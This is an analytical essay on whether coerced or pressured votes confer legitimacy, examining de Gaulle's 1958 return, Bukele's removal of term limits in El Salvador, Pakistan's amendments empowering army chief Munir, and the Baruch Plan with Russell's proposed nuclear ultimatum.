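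De Gaulle's defenders reply that his return was legal, and so not a coup, because the president nominated him, the Assembly voted for him and the voters approved his constitution. The paratroopers never landed. Even the Socialist Tanguy Prigent, who spoke against him in the debate, was convinced that de Gaulle had no part in the plot. Within four years de Gaulle had given Algeria its independence, which the men of 13 May had opposed, and put down a revolt by some of the generals who had helped to bring him back.

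The reply is convincing about what de Gaulle intended but not about how he got the votes. This was coercion on either baseline, because the army threatened to do something it had no right to do, and the threat changed the outcome. Pflimlin had a majority in the Assembly until it became clear that he could not defend it. De Gaulle did not make the threat, but he knew about it, declined to condemn it and accepted what he gained from it. French contract law would not have helped him, because it lets a victim of threats escape a contract even when a third party made the threats. It seems fair to call the army's part in these events a successful coup, and to say that de Gaulle benefited from it and then turned against the people behind it.

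### Why the second transfer lasted

One difference between the two laws is their written limits. Pétain's law set no deadline and named no principle of government, and "work, family and fatherland" ruled out almost nothing. The 1958 law set out many requirements for the new constitution. But written limits need somebody who can insist on them, since Hitler's Enabling Act had limits too, and de Gaulle bypassed his new constitution in 1962, when he introduced direct election of the president by a referendum that most jurists thought unconstitutional. In 1958 the committee met, the parties were still active, and the referendum on the constitution was only months away. In 1940 the one serious condition, ratification by the nation, depended on Pétain's goodwill. It mainly gave his opponents another argument, because even someone who accepted the vote of 10 July could say that he had not met its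 terms.

The referendum distinguishes 1958 from 1940 less than it may seem to. Pétain was extremely popular in the summer of 1940 and would probably have won a vote by a huge margin, but it is hard to believe that de Gaulle would then have recognised his regime in 1944. Louis-Napoleon won a plebiscite after his coup and another a few months before he fell. A later popular vote can count as ratification only so far as people are free to refuse by then. Mainland voters in September 1958 were much freer than the Assembly had been in June, though not entirely free.

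The events after the referendum matter more. Vichy interned opponents, barred Jews from public office within three months and never held a national election. The Fifth Republic also committed serious abuses, especially during the Algerian war, when the government seized newspapers and the Paris police killed dozens of Algerian demonstrators in October 1961. But the French could still remove their rulers, and they used that power. Mendès France and Mitterrand lost their seats in the November 1958 election but went on attacking the regime in print. Mitterrand won 45 percent of the vote against de Gaulle in the presidential election of 1965. De Gaulle resigned the day after he lost a referendum in 1969. Mitterrand became president in 1981 and governed for fourteen years under the constitution he had denounced.

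Mendès France had proposed something like this test in his speech. He distinguished the formal legitimacy of votes and procedures from a deeper kind, which he said de Gaulle would have only if he restored liberty, brought the army back under discipline and ended torture. On that view, the vote of 1 June gave de Gaulle no right to rule, and he had to earn one afterwards. De Gaulle did bring the army back under discipline and largely restored liberty, but torture in Algeria continued after he took power. Mendès France never accepted the new institutions.

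Success also explains some of the difference, though mainly in how people responded to each transfer rather than in whether it was rightful. In 1940 and 1941 Pétain's government looked like the winning side, the United States recognised it, and very few people in France treated it as void. It became void in practice because Germany lost the war and de Gaulle, who had rejected the vote from the start, took power. If the generals who rebelled in Algiers in April 1961 had beaten de Gaulle, the vote of June 1958 would probably now have a much worse reputation, even though he would have obtained it in the same way.

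## El Salvador and Pakistan: popular support and pressure on legislators

El Salvador's Legislative Assembly and Pakistan's parliament have each recently removed important limits on one man's power. Both were meeting normally, with recorded votes and an opposition in the chamber, whereas the French parliaments of 1940 and 1958 voted during emergencies. The two men are Nayib Bukele, El Salvador's president since 2019, whom most voters seem to support, and Asim Munir, the unelected head of Pakistan's army since 2022. Several Pakistani politicians allege that the government used abductions and threats to get some of the votes it needed, but the government denies this.

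### El Salvador: soldiers first, then voters

On 9 February 2020 Bukele walked into the Assembly with armed soldiers and police and sat in the Assembly president's chair. He wanted the deputies to approve a $109 million loan for security equipment. Other parties held nearly all the seats, and most deputies had stayed away. Bukele prayed, told the crowd outside that God had asked him to be patient, and gave the deputies a week. This was coercion on either baseline, but the deputies did not approve the loan, and the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court ordered him not to use the armed forces in this way.

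A year later, in February 2021, voters gave Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas ("New Ideas"), 56 of the Assembly's 84 seats. On its first day, 1 May, the new Assembly dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the constitutional chamber and chose their replacements the same night. That September the new judges ruled that a president could run for a second consecutive term, which the constitution had until then been understood to forbid.

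Bukele won the February 2024 election with 84 percent of the vote, against 6 percent for the right-wing party ARENA, according to Mejor Informado's *Nayib Bukele se postula para un tercer mandato en El Salvador*. *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (Colón and Ramazzini, 2026) reports that the head of the electoral tribunal suspected someone of deliberately crashing the system that transmitted the results, and that nobody thoroughly investigated. But a faulty count can hardly explain a lead of more than seventy points that every poll had predicted. Electoral rules played a larger part in his party's control of the Assembly. Before the election, the old Assembly cut its seats from 84 to 60 and changed how it allocated them. Nuevas Ideas then won 54 of the 60 seats with about 70 percent of the vote.

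On 31 July 2025 the Assembly voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and abolish the second round of presidential elections. Confidencial's *El Salvador Approves Indefinite Presidential Re-Election, Backed by Bukele-Controlled Legislature* (2025) reports that the deputies waived the normal procedure and did not study the proposal in committee. According to International IDEA's *El Salvador* (2025), they also cut Bukele's current term from five years to three so that he could run under the new rules in 2027.

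Until January 2025, one Assembly had to approve a constitutional amendment and the next had to ratify it, so voters had an election in between. The Assembly then changed the rule so that a single legislature could do both with a three-quarters majority. If the old rule had still applied in July, Salvadorans could have voted on the deputies who wanted indefinite re-election before it took effect. They would probably have kept most of them in office, so it is odd that the party didn't wait.

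Ana Figueroa, the deputy who proposed the amendment, argued that it gave Salvadorans more choice, according to Dominican Today's *El Salvador’s Assembly greenlights indefinite presidential re-election and six-year terms* (2025). Marcela Villatoro of ARENA, one of the three deputies who voted against it, replied that indefinite re-election concentrates power and encourages corruption and nepotism. Figueroa's argument has some merit because term limits stop voters from keeping a president they like, but they also protect voters who may later want to remove a president and find that he controls the courts and the electoral authorities.

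### What Salvadorans gained

In 2015 El Salvador had more than 6,600 homicides, a rate of about 103 per 100,000 people and one of the highest in the world. The rate had already halved by 2018, the year before Bukele took office. In March 2022 gangs killed 87 people in three days, and the Assembly declared a state of exception that suspended several constitutional rights. It has renewed the measure every month since. For 2024 the government reported 114 homicides, or about 1.9 per 100,000. The official count leaves out people whom the police kill in clashes, but they are far too few to account for the fall.

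El Salvador has jailed more than 84,000 suspects, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; El Salvador* (2026) describes mass arbitrary detention, enforced disappearances and torture, but also says that gang violence has declined markedly.

In a May 2026 poll by Iudop, the polling institute of the Jesuit university UCA in San Salvador, 96.6 percent of respondents said that crime had fallen under Bukele's government, and only 3.4 percent had been victims of a crime that year (*Encuesta de evaluación del séptimo año de gobierno de Nayib Bukele*, 2026). People who support Bukele for this reason are responding to evidence they can check in their own streets, without relying on official statistics, so their consent counts as persuaded.

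There is more reason to doubt the 2021 election. That December, the United States Treasury alleged that Bukele's government had secretly given gang leaders money and prison privileges in return for fewer killings and electoral support for Nuevas Ideas. Bukele denied it. If the allegation is true, he manipulated voters by misleading them about why killings had fallen, and that election gave him the Assembly that replaced the judges. This deception would not explain his support since 2022, because the mass arrests are public knowledge.

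### How much of the support is freely given

In the May 2026 poll, 87.8 percent rated Bukele's performance as good or very good, and 80.6 percent agreed that he should have another term. But 55.8 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that someone who criticised the government or the president in public would suffer for it. When asked what would happen to such a critic, respondents most often said arrest or prison. Half said they had become more careful about sharing their political opinions.

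These answers make the approval figure harder to trust. Iudop's interviewers questioned 1,271 people face to face in their homes, according to its director (Álvarez, 2026). Respondents who fear the government might well hesitate to criticise the president to a stranger who knows where they live.

Answers about fear put rough limits on how much of Bukele's reported approval could be insincere. When asked directly whether they feared intimidation for speaking about national affairs, 20.1 percent of respondents said they felt much or some fear, 19.7 percent said a little and 60.2 percent said none. If everyone in the first group falsely claimed to approve of Bukele out of fear, his real approval would be 67.7 percent. If everyone who felt a little fear did the same, it would be 48 percent. Both assumptions are extreme, because many frightened people probably do support him and others probably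 said they disapproved. The calculation also assumes that people who reported no fear were telling the truth, but some may have hidden their fear. Indirect survey methods can estimate how many people conceal their views, but these polls asked openly.

The same respondents criticised much else. In May, 45.6 percent said that the deputies were not working to solve the country's main problems, and 68.6 percent were dissatisfied with their local mayor's office, although Nuevas Ideas and its allies run nearly all of them. Six months earlier, about two thirds had said that a mining law Bukele wanted brought the population little or no benefit (Álvarez, 2026, *Security stability versus fragility in the economy*). More than half thought that religious leaders, environmentalists and lawyers arrested under the state of exception should be released if the evidence was insufficient, or get an alternative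 to detention. People too frightened to criticise anything would not have given these answers, but respondents may still be more cautious about criticising Bukele himself than a mining law.

Changes over time do not settle whether fear inflates Bukele's approval. His approval went from 91.3 percent in mid-2024, as Centroamérica360's *Bukele con altos índices de aprobación en quinto año de gestión* reports, to 84.3 percent in 2025 and 87.8 percent in 2026. The share who saw at least a small chance that critics would suffer was 85.3 percent in 2024, according to El Salvador Now's *Fear is used by the government to keep people under control* (2024), 73 percent in 2025 and 72.2 percent in 2026. Both figures fell from 2024 to 2025, as they would if fear were inflating his approval, but the next year approval rose while fear barely changed. Some of the fear also predates the state of exception.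 El Salvador Now's *Latinobarometer* (2023) reports that in 2023, 61 percent expected trouble for voicing their opinions publicly, the same share as in 2020.

A majority of Salvadorans probably support Bukele sincerely, though these polls cannot show how large that majority is. They may also sincerely accept concentrated power, which goes further than liking the president. In the previous year's poll, Iudop's *Encuesta de evaluación del sexto año de gobierno de Nayib Bukele* (2025), 52.2 percent agreed that an authoritarian government can sometimes be better than a democratic one. Yet about 86 percent said it was very important to respect the constitution. Many people presumably see no conflict between these views, since the court ruled in 2021 that the constitution allowed his re-election.

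Salvadorans can judge whether their own street is safe much better than they can judge what happens in the prisons or the ministries. In 2025, 70.5 percent said that government corruption had fallen. They cannot verify this without journalists, prosecutors and auditors who can investigate freely. But the government has frozen the bank accounts and property of the shareholders of *El Faro*, the newspaper that published Colón and Ramazzini's article, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *President Nayib Bukele*. Belief that corruption has fallen is therefore partly a guess, and support based on it is less informed than support based on safety can be.

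Bukele will seek a third term on 28 February 2027. *Haremos historia, otra vez* (García, 2026) reports that he registered in November 2026 and said that parties and international observers could take part freely. Eleven parties may compete, but Colón and Ramazzini write that the state has refused to pay opposition parties their public funding, and that the electoral tribunal's new president is a ruling-party insider and a relative of the Assembly's president. In the May poll, about 63 percent said they would vote for Nuevas Ideas, and about 2 percent for ARENA and the left-wing FMLN combined. Another 30 percent would vote for nobody, did not know or would not say. When asked who should govern, 22.7 percent wanted an entirely new party. Some dissatisfied voters evidently have nobody they want to vote for, and the restrictions on the opposition make it harder for anyone to win them over.

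His popularity also helps him abroad. Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador's Democracy Is Dying* (2025) criticizes foreign governments for mostly staying silent, partly out of deference to his approval ratings. His perceived legitimacy at home has thus made it easier for them to overlook how he removed the judges.

### Pakistan's 26th Amendment

Pakistan's army has ruled directly for about half of the country's history and has strongly influenced most of its civilian governments. In the general election of February 2024, candidates backed by the PTI, the party of the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan, won more seats than any other group. They had to stand as independents because the PTI had lost the right to use its election symbol. Khan's rivals formed a coalition under Shehbaz Sharif, whom the army was widely believed to prefer.

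The coalition wanted more control over the Supreme Court. The most senior judge had automatically become chief justice until the 26th Amendment, of October 2024, let a committee of twelve legislators choose among the three most senior. The amendment also gave politicians more weight in the commission that appoints judges and created special benches for constitutional cases. Within two days of the amendment's passage, the committee chose Yahya Afridi over Mansoor Ali Shah, who had been next in line.

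There was a respectable case for some reform. Pakistani courts had removed two elected prime ministers since 2012 and had earlier approved military coups. In 2006 the two main parties of the later coalition, then both opposing a general, had jointly proposed a separate constitutional court. Many of their members therefore had reasons besides threats to vote yes.

But an amendment needs two thirds of all the members of each house, which is 64 of 96 senators and 224 of 336 members of the National Assembly, and the coalition did not have the votes. It got some of the missing votes by bargaining with Maulana Fazlur Rehman, who leads the religious party JUI-F. After weeks of negotiation, he obtained benches within the existing court in place of a separate constitutional court, and a promise to end interest-based banking by 2028, and his party voted for the amendment.

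The government also needed votes from members whose parties opposed the bill. In 2022 the Supreme Court had ruled that votes cast against a party's instructions on such bills would not count. It reversed this ruling on 3 October 2024, less than three weeks before the vote, so defectors' votes would now count, although they still risked losing their seats.

The Senate passed the amendment by 65 to 4 and the National Assembly by 225 to 12, each with one more vote than it needed.

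Two of the 65 senators belonged to the Balochistan National Party, which opposed the amendment. Its leader, Akhtar Mengal, alleged that the authorities had abducted or threatened both of them and pressured their families. One of the two, Qasim Ronjho, resigned soon afterwards and said he had acted under pressure. The PTI alleged that its legislators and their relatives had also been abducted or threatened. The government denied all of this.

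Mengal and the PTI had an obvious motive to discredit the vote, and the public evidence consists mainly of statements by the people involved. Fazlur Rehman's claims are harder to dismiss as partisan, because he supported the amendment even though he had complained during the negotiations that members of his own party were facing threats and offers of money. With such narrow margins, somebody might have used threats, but somebody might also have offered bribes or favours, and a senator who changed his mind for ordinary reasons might have attracted suspicion. It seems likely that some legislators came under improper pressure. Outsiders have no reliable way to know whether it changed the result, because that depends on what a handful of people would otherwise have done.

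If the allegation about the two senators is true, though, the coercion was decisive, because without them the bill would have had 63 votes in the Senate, too few to pass. By contrast, the arrests in Germany in 1933 did not alone create the majority for the Enabling Act.

### The 27th Amendment

The judges helped make the next amendment easier to pass. In July 2024 the Supreme Court had awarded the PTI a share of the seats reserved for women and religious minorities, which would have kept the coalition well below two thirds. In June 2025 a constitutional bench, one of those created by the 26th Amendment, reversed that decision. The seats went to other parties, mostly in the government, so the coalition no longer needed defectors in the National Assembly. In November 2025 the Assembly passed the 27th Amendment by 234 to 4.

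The Senate vote was still close. The bill received 64 votes, the minimum needed, including one each from the PTI and JUI-F, although both parties opposed it. The PTI senator, Saifullah Abro, said he had voted in support of Munir, whom the government had promoted to field marshal after a brief conflict with India that May. By his own account, he was persuaded, and he announced that he would resign. JUI-F, Fazlur Rehman's party, voted against the amendment in the lower house, partly because it created the separate constitutional court that he had negotiated to block thirteen months earlier.

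The amendment also rewrote the constitution's article on the armed forces. It abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs and gave the army chief a second post, Chief of Defence Forces, with command of the navy and air force. An officer promoted to field marshal keeps the rank and its privileges for life, and criminal courts can never try him. Parliament can remove him only by the procedure for impeaching a president, which takes two thirds of its total membership, while a simple majority of the National Assembly can remove the prime minister. In practice these clauses protect Munir. He was due to retire in 2027 but can now stay until at least November 2030, according to DNA India's *आर्मी चीफ से ‘सुपर पावर’ तक* ("From army chief to superpower").

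Two Supreme Court judges, including Mansoor Ali Shah, resigned in protest. The International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers, had criticised the 26th Amendment as a blow to judicial independence, and it condemned the 27th even more strongly. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights commissioner, said that parliament had adopted the 27th, like the 26th, hastily and without broad consultation, and warned that the immunity would weaken control over the armed forces. Pakistan's foreign ministry answered that changing the constitution was a matter for the country's elected representatives.

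### The law of August 2026 and the nuclear forces

Parliament filled in the details in August 2026 by passing a Defence Forces Act and amending the law on nuclear command. The cabinet approved the draft act on 20 August, according to Daily Pakistan's *Defence Forces Act 2026 Draft gets Cabinet Nod* (2026). The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026) reports that the National Assembly passed it the same day, while the opposition boycotted the vote and walked out. Members can have had only a few hours to read the version the cabinet approved.

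The act lets the Chief of Defence Forces command the services, which the old chairman could only coordinate. In the Indian Express' *Pakistan grants Army chief unprecedented legal power over all armed forces*, Inam Raheim, a lawyer and former officer, says the chief can now dismiss officers by letter, without the cabinet submission that the law used to require. The government's stated aims are closer coordination and faster decisions in a crisis. Hafiz Ahsaan Ahmad Khokhar, a Supreme Court advocate, compares the act to laws in Britain, Canada and Australia, but in those countries the top post rotates among the services and does not carry lifelong immunity from prosecution.

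The 27th Amendment also created a commander for the nuclear forces, who must come from the army and whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation. This gives Munir a large say in who has charge of the weapons. The power to order their use is separate, and a 2010 law gave it to a National Command Authority chaired by the prime minister. DNA India, an Indian outlet writing about a rival's army, calls the whole change a "soft coup" and says that all the resources connected with nuclear weapons now come under Munir and that civilians rule in name only. The change matters even if Munir cannot order a launch alone, because a prime minister who disagreed with him in a crisis would be relying on officers whose careers Munir controls.

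### Voters, legislators and the courts

Coercion is much easier in a legislature than in an electorate. To win a reasonably secret ballot by fear, a ruler has to frighten a large share of the population, and many people may still vote against him once they are alone. In Pakistan's Senate, the votes of two members were enough. Legislators there also vote on amendments in an open division, so anyone who had threatened or paid them could check whether they had complied.

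Legislators' consent is therefore weak evidence of what the public wants when the outcome depends on a few defectors. The Pakistani members who defected had won their seats with the support of parties that opposed the amendments, and their voters could not vote them out until the next election. Munir may well be popular, especially since the conflict with India, but Pakistanis have not voted on his powers.

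In El Salvador, the deputies did roughly what their voters had elected them to do, and there is no sign that anyone had to threaten them in 2025. The Assembly's vote is therefore better evidence of public support than of the deputies' independent judgment. Thirty-two percent of Salvadorans said that deputies represent Bukele when they vote, and 4.9 percent said that deputies represent the people who voted for them. The deputies of February 2020 could refuse Bukele because their seats did not depend on him.

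Both governments also changed the courts before they took the largest powers. Bukele's Assembly replaced the constitutional judges four years before it abolished term limits, and Pakistan's coalition reshaped the Supreme Court a year before it gave Munir immunity. The judges who would hear any challenge to the later step therefore owed their positions to the people who had taken it. Abdul Moiz Jaferii, a Karachi lawyer cited by the Indian Express, doubts that Pakistan still has a court independent enough to rule on the new command.

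Bukele and Munir differ in how citizens could withdraw their consent. Salvadorans can in principle vote Bukele out in February 2027, though that would depend heavily on an independent count. Pakistanis could replace their government at the next general election, but the new government would need two thirds of parliament to remove Munir as field marshal.

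## Nuclear weapons: a proposed ultimatum and an unequal treaty

Governments can sign away powers by treaty, much as parliaments do by statute. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, asked every other country to agree never to make them. It offered to give up its own at the end of the process. The Soviet Union refused, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the West to threaten it with war unless it accepted. Western governments never made that threat. Two decades later the Americans and the Soviets together drafted a treaty under which five states have kept their nuclear weapons and nearly all others have promised not to have any.

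### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), the text of his speech, describes an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security. The Authority would also license and inspect all other atomic work, control the world's uranium and thorium, and alone be allowed to research atomic explosives. Baruch thought this arrangement would make cheating easier to spot, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a clear sign of a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess what its owners intended.

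Most of this came from a report that a State Department committee had finished in March with help from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these negotiations, explains that the report would have spread the Authority's plants across many countries, so each side would have some on its own soil if the Authority collapsed. Baruch kept this idea, left more of the mining to private companies, and put much more weight on punishing violators.

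The Authority would itself have held concentrated power, since no single state could have stopped it. Soviet leaders asked who would run it. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, expected that any such body would be "in reality, probably… American". This was a reasonable expectation because the United States and its allies dominated the UN at the time.

### The veto at San Francisco

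Baruch's plan for punishment conflicted with the UN Charter, which let any permanent member of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France or China) veto the Council's decisions on matters of substance. Baruch wanted them to give up this veto in atomic cases, so that there would be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that punishment had to be quick because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

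Smaller states had accepted the veto only a year earlier, at the San Francisco conference that wrote the Charter. The great powers had settled the voting rule among themselves at Yalta. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led the push for an amendment to stop them from using the veto to block the peaceful settlement of disputes. The great powers answered that there would be no organisation without the veto. Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the other delegates and told them they would be doing the same if they defeated the veto. The Australian amendment failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

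This was hard bargaining, but whether it was coercion is less clear. A small state that refused would have been left in a world without the United Nations, which was no worse than the world it already lived in. Compared with that baseline, the great powers were making an offer. But in 1943 the Americans, British, Soviets and Chinese had publicly promised an organisation based on the "sovereign equality" of all peace-loving states. If that promise entitled small states to equal terms, the great powers were threatening to withhold something they owed. The fifteen abstentions suggest that many delegations disliked the veto but did not want to risk the Charter over it.

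Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate to the Atomic Energy Commission, would not make an exception to the veto rule so soon. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, quoted him as saying that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances". Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that even delegates who had applauded Baruch privately called his veto clause "unrealistic".

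Several American critics thought that Baruch was fighting for a clause of little use. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could take whatever action they wanted, including war, and no vote in the Security Council could stop them. The columnist Walter Lippmann made a similar objection. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with them and suggest that Baruch had praised the clause so loudly at home that he could no longer trade it away.

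That is right about military force, but the clause would still have mattered. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could not have stopped a majority it had no hope of winning over from authorising its punishment in the name of the whole world, and it would have agreed to this in advance. That formal consent would have been very useful to a government sending its soldiers to war.

### Who would disarm first

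The order of events was at least as hard to agree on. Baruch's plan required states to agree on a system of control and put it into effect before the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to find out how much uranium and thorium every country had.

The United States could therefore learn about Soviet resources before giving up anything important, and then still back out. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace had noticed the same problem. He wrote that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before he decided whether to continue.

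Five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of its coming into force. Only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Gromyko defended this order in February 1947, in a debate recorded in the UN *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He said that the American plan served to preserve one country's monopoly and postponed the prohibition of the bomb indefinitely, because a full system of control would take a long time to work out even if all went well. He argued that states had already banned poison gas and germ warfare by treaty, so they could also ban a weapon that mainly killed civilians, and that work on inspection could continue in the meantime.

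Baruch had partly answered this in his speech by saying that nobody would trust a promise without a means of enforcing it. The ban on gas had no inspectors, and a country could hide bombs as easily as gas. The Americans also had a military reason to wait. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, explains that they were rapidly sending their troops home, saw the Soviet army as a threat to Europe, and would not give up the bomb without adequate controls. Both governments had sound reasons not to go first, and neither trusted the other enough to do it anyway.

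Better terms might not have helped, because Joseph Stalin wanted his own bomb. He started a crash programme in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an introduction to cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In the autumn of 1946, Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject any verification. Molotov then asked permission to propose permanent international inspection, and Stalin agreed. They also had to look reasonable to other governments, so the proposal does not show that they wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up making the bomb.

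The Americans were hardly more sincere by then. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Truman's administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. They also cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on a problem that would have remained even if both sides had acted in good faith: inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may show it exactly where to attack the other. Foreign inspectors who located Soviet reactors, for example, would have identified targets for American bombers.

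At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use the veto that Baruch had wanted to suspend.

Baruch's proposal was an offer rather than a threat. A government that refused it would have been no worse off, since the American monopoly it disliked already existed. A government that joined could have faced severe penalties for breaking the rules, but it would have agreed to them when it signed. Russell wanted to threaten governments to get them to sign in the first place.

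### Russell's ultimatum

Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War but had supported the Second. He believed that some wars were justified and that only a world government with its own armed force could prevent an eventual atomic war. In an October 1945 article, he proposed a confederation for this purpose. He wrote that if the Soviet Union still refused to join after time to reflect, the conditions for a justifiable war would exist, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". The conditions were that persuasion had failed, the war could be won without exhausting everyone, the world government was democratic, and the war would make later wars less likely.

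Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, reviewed more than a dozen public statements that Russell made between 1945 and 1948 about war with the Soviet Union. The clearest is from a speech to the Royal Empire Society in December 1947. Russell imagined an alliance strong enough to tell the Soviet Union, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think that the Soviets would give way. If they did not, he said, the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government, provided that the war happened soon.

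To describe such statements, Perkins distinguishes several policies that people tend to confuse. The simplest is that the West should attack the Soviet Union now or in the near future. Another is that the West should go to war unless the Soviets, under threat, accept international control. He then separates advocates who recommend the threat because they think the Soviets will probably give in from those who recommend it even though they think the Soviets probably will not. Perkins holds that this difference matters morally, because only the second group recommends something they expect to lead directly to war.

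Perkins argues that Russell took the more hopeful position in public until the end of 1947. In March 1948, shortly after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, Russell still recommended the threat but gave no opinion on whether it would succeed.

By May, Russell expected the ultimatum to fail. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, a letter to an American psychiatrist, Russell (1948) wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war," and added that he hoped he was wrong. He expected the Soviet army to overrun western Europe and most of the educated people there to die in labour camps. The first atomic bombs would have to fall on western Europe because Russia would be out of reach. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote. He did allow that waiting might make it possible to defend western Germany and Italy. Military strategists had told him that in a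 few years the West would be stronger and the Soviets would still have no bomb, but the Soviets tested one fifteen months after his letter.

Others had ideas similar to Russell's. Zaidi and Dafoe mention several American generals who favoured using force to keep the Soviets from getting the bomb. They also mention George Eliot, a military analyst whose 1949 book proposed a similar ultimatum. Moscow would have to accept the Baruch Plan, or American bombers would destroy its atomic plants.

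### Whether it matters that a threat will probably work

In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz objects to calling Russell's policy preventive war. He argues that Russell proposed a threat in order to avoid war, as a police officer might threaten a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession without wanting anyone executed. An advocate of preventive war wants the war itself. Blitz's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly asked people willing to bomb the Soviets tomorrow why they should not do it today. The Soviets could have satisfied Russell by accepting inspection, but nothing they could have done would have satisfied von Neumann. Blitz adds that the threat's likelihood of success does not decide whether it was justified.

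Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, a reply to Blitz, largely accepts the distinction but finds Blitz's wording too mild. Blitz has Russell say that if the Soviets refused the plan, the West should conditionally threaten war, which sounds as if a threat was the worst they would face. But Russell admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Perkins concludes that threatening war while expecting a refusal is morally equivalent to recommending war, and that Russell did this in the letter to Marseille.

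A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Let *E* be the cost of a war before the Soviets have the bomb and *L* the cost of a war afterwards. Let *q* be the probability of that later war if nobody makes a threat, and *p* the probability that the Soviets give in to one. Suppose too that either giving in or losing an early war would remove the danger of the later one. The threat then has a lower expected cost than doing nothing if

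$$(1-p)E < qL$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that an early war would do 1 unit of harm and a later war would do 5. According to Blitz, Russell put the chances of war at six to four in the early 1950s, which makes *q* 0.6. The right-hand side is then 3, while the left-hand side cannot exceed 1. On these numbers, making the threat would be better even if the Soviets were certain to refuse, so Blitz is right that the likelihood of success need not decide the matter. But the same numbers would also justify attacking without warning, a policy Blitz says Russell rejected, if the only alternative were to do nothing.

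If *q* is only 0.1, the right-hand side falls to 0.5, and the threat is worth making only if the Soviets are more likely than not to give in. So Russell's case depended heavily on his belief that a later nuclear war was likely. Perkins similarly argues that Russell underestimated the chance of peaceful coexistence in his letter to Marseille. The two sides avoided a nuclear war, which doesn't prove that the chance of one was low but does make it harder to accept 0.6 as the basis for starting a war. The calculation also leaves out whether anyone had a right to threaten millions of people who had done nothing, and whether an emergency could ever give them that right.

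Perkins's distinction would have made little difference to the Soviet government. If it had signed to avoid an atomic attack, it would have signed under coercion, whether Russell had been hopeful or pessimistic about its answer. His expectations affect how much blame he deserved for proposing the threat. Blitz's comparison with the police officer also counts against a coerced treaty, because a confession made to escape execution is poor evidence of guilt.

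The threat probably would not have produced a signature, and a signature probably would not have been enough. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed patient containment of the Soviet Union, warned in 1947 that open threats could leave its leaders unable to back down even if they saw that it was sensible. Blitz regards Russell's failure to answer Kennan as a weakness. The United States also had fewer than twenty atomic bombs in 1947, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, and many American planners expected any war to begin with the loss of much of Europe. Even after signing, the Soviets would have had to let inspectors in year after year. If Stalin had signed out of fear and then obstructed the inspectors, the West would have had to threaten him again, and by the end of 1949 he could have threatened it in return.

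Russell's later accounts confused the matter. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". After Marseille published the letter the following year, Russell said he had forgotten ever recommending a threat of war, though he had plainly described doing so in print in 1951. Perkins suspects that he wanted to draw attention away from the letter's contents because he had become a leader of the movement against nuclear weapons. Blitz blames confusion and exasperation, since for years Russell had correctly denied supporting a preventive war and admitted recommending the threat of one, while his critics treated the two as the same.

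### Five states with bombs and the rest without

By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop more countries from acquiring them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Under the treaty, only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. They are the five countries that hold the veto in the Security Council.

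The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, the treaty confirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members undertake to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, with no date set. In 1947 Gromyko had complained that the American plan put off the abolition of the bomb indefinitely. In 1968, when he was foreign minister of a nuclear power, his government signed a treaty that did much the same. The treaty was also less demanding than Baruch's plan. No international authority took over anyone's reactors, and the five did not have to open their weapons plants to inspectors.

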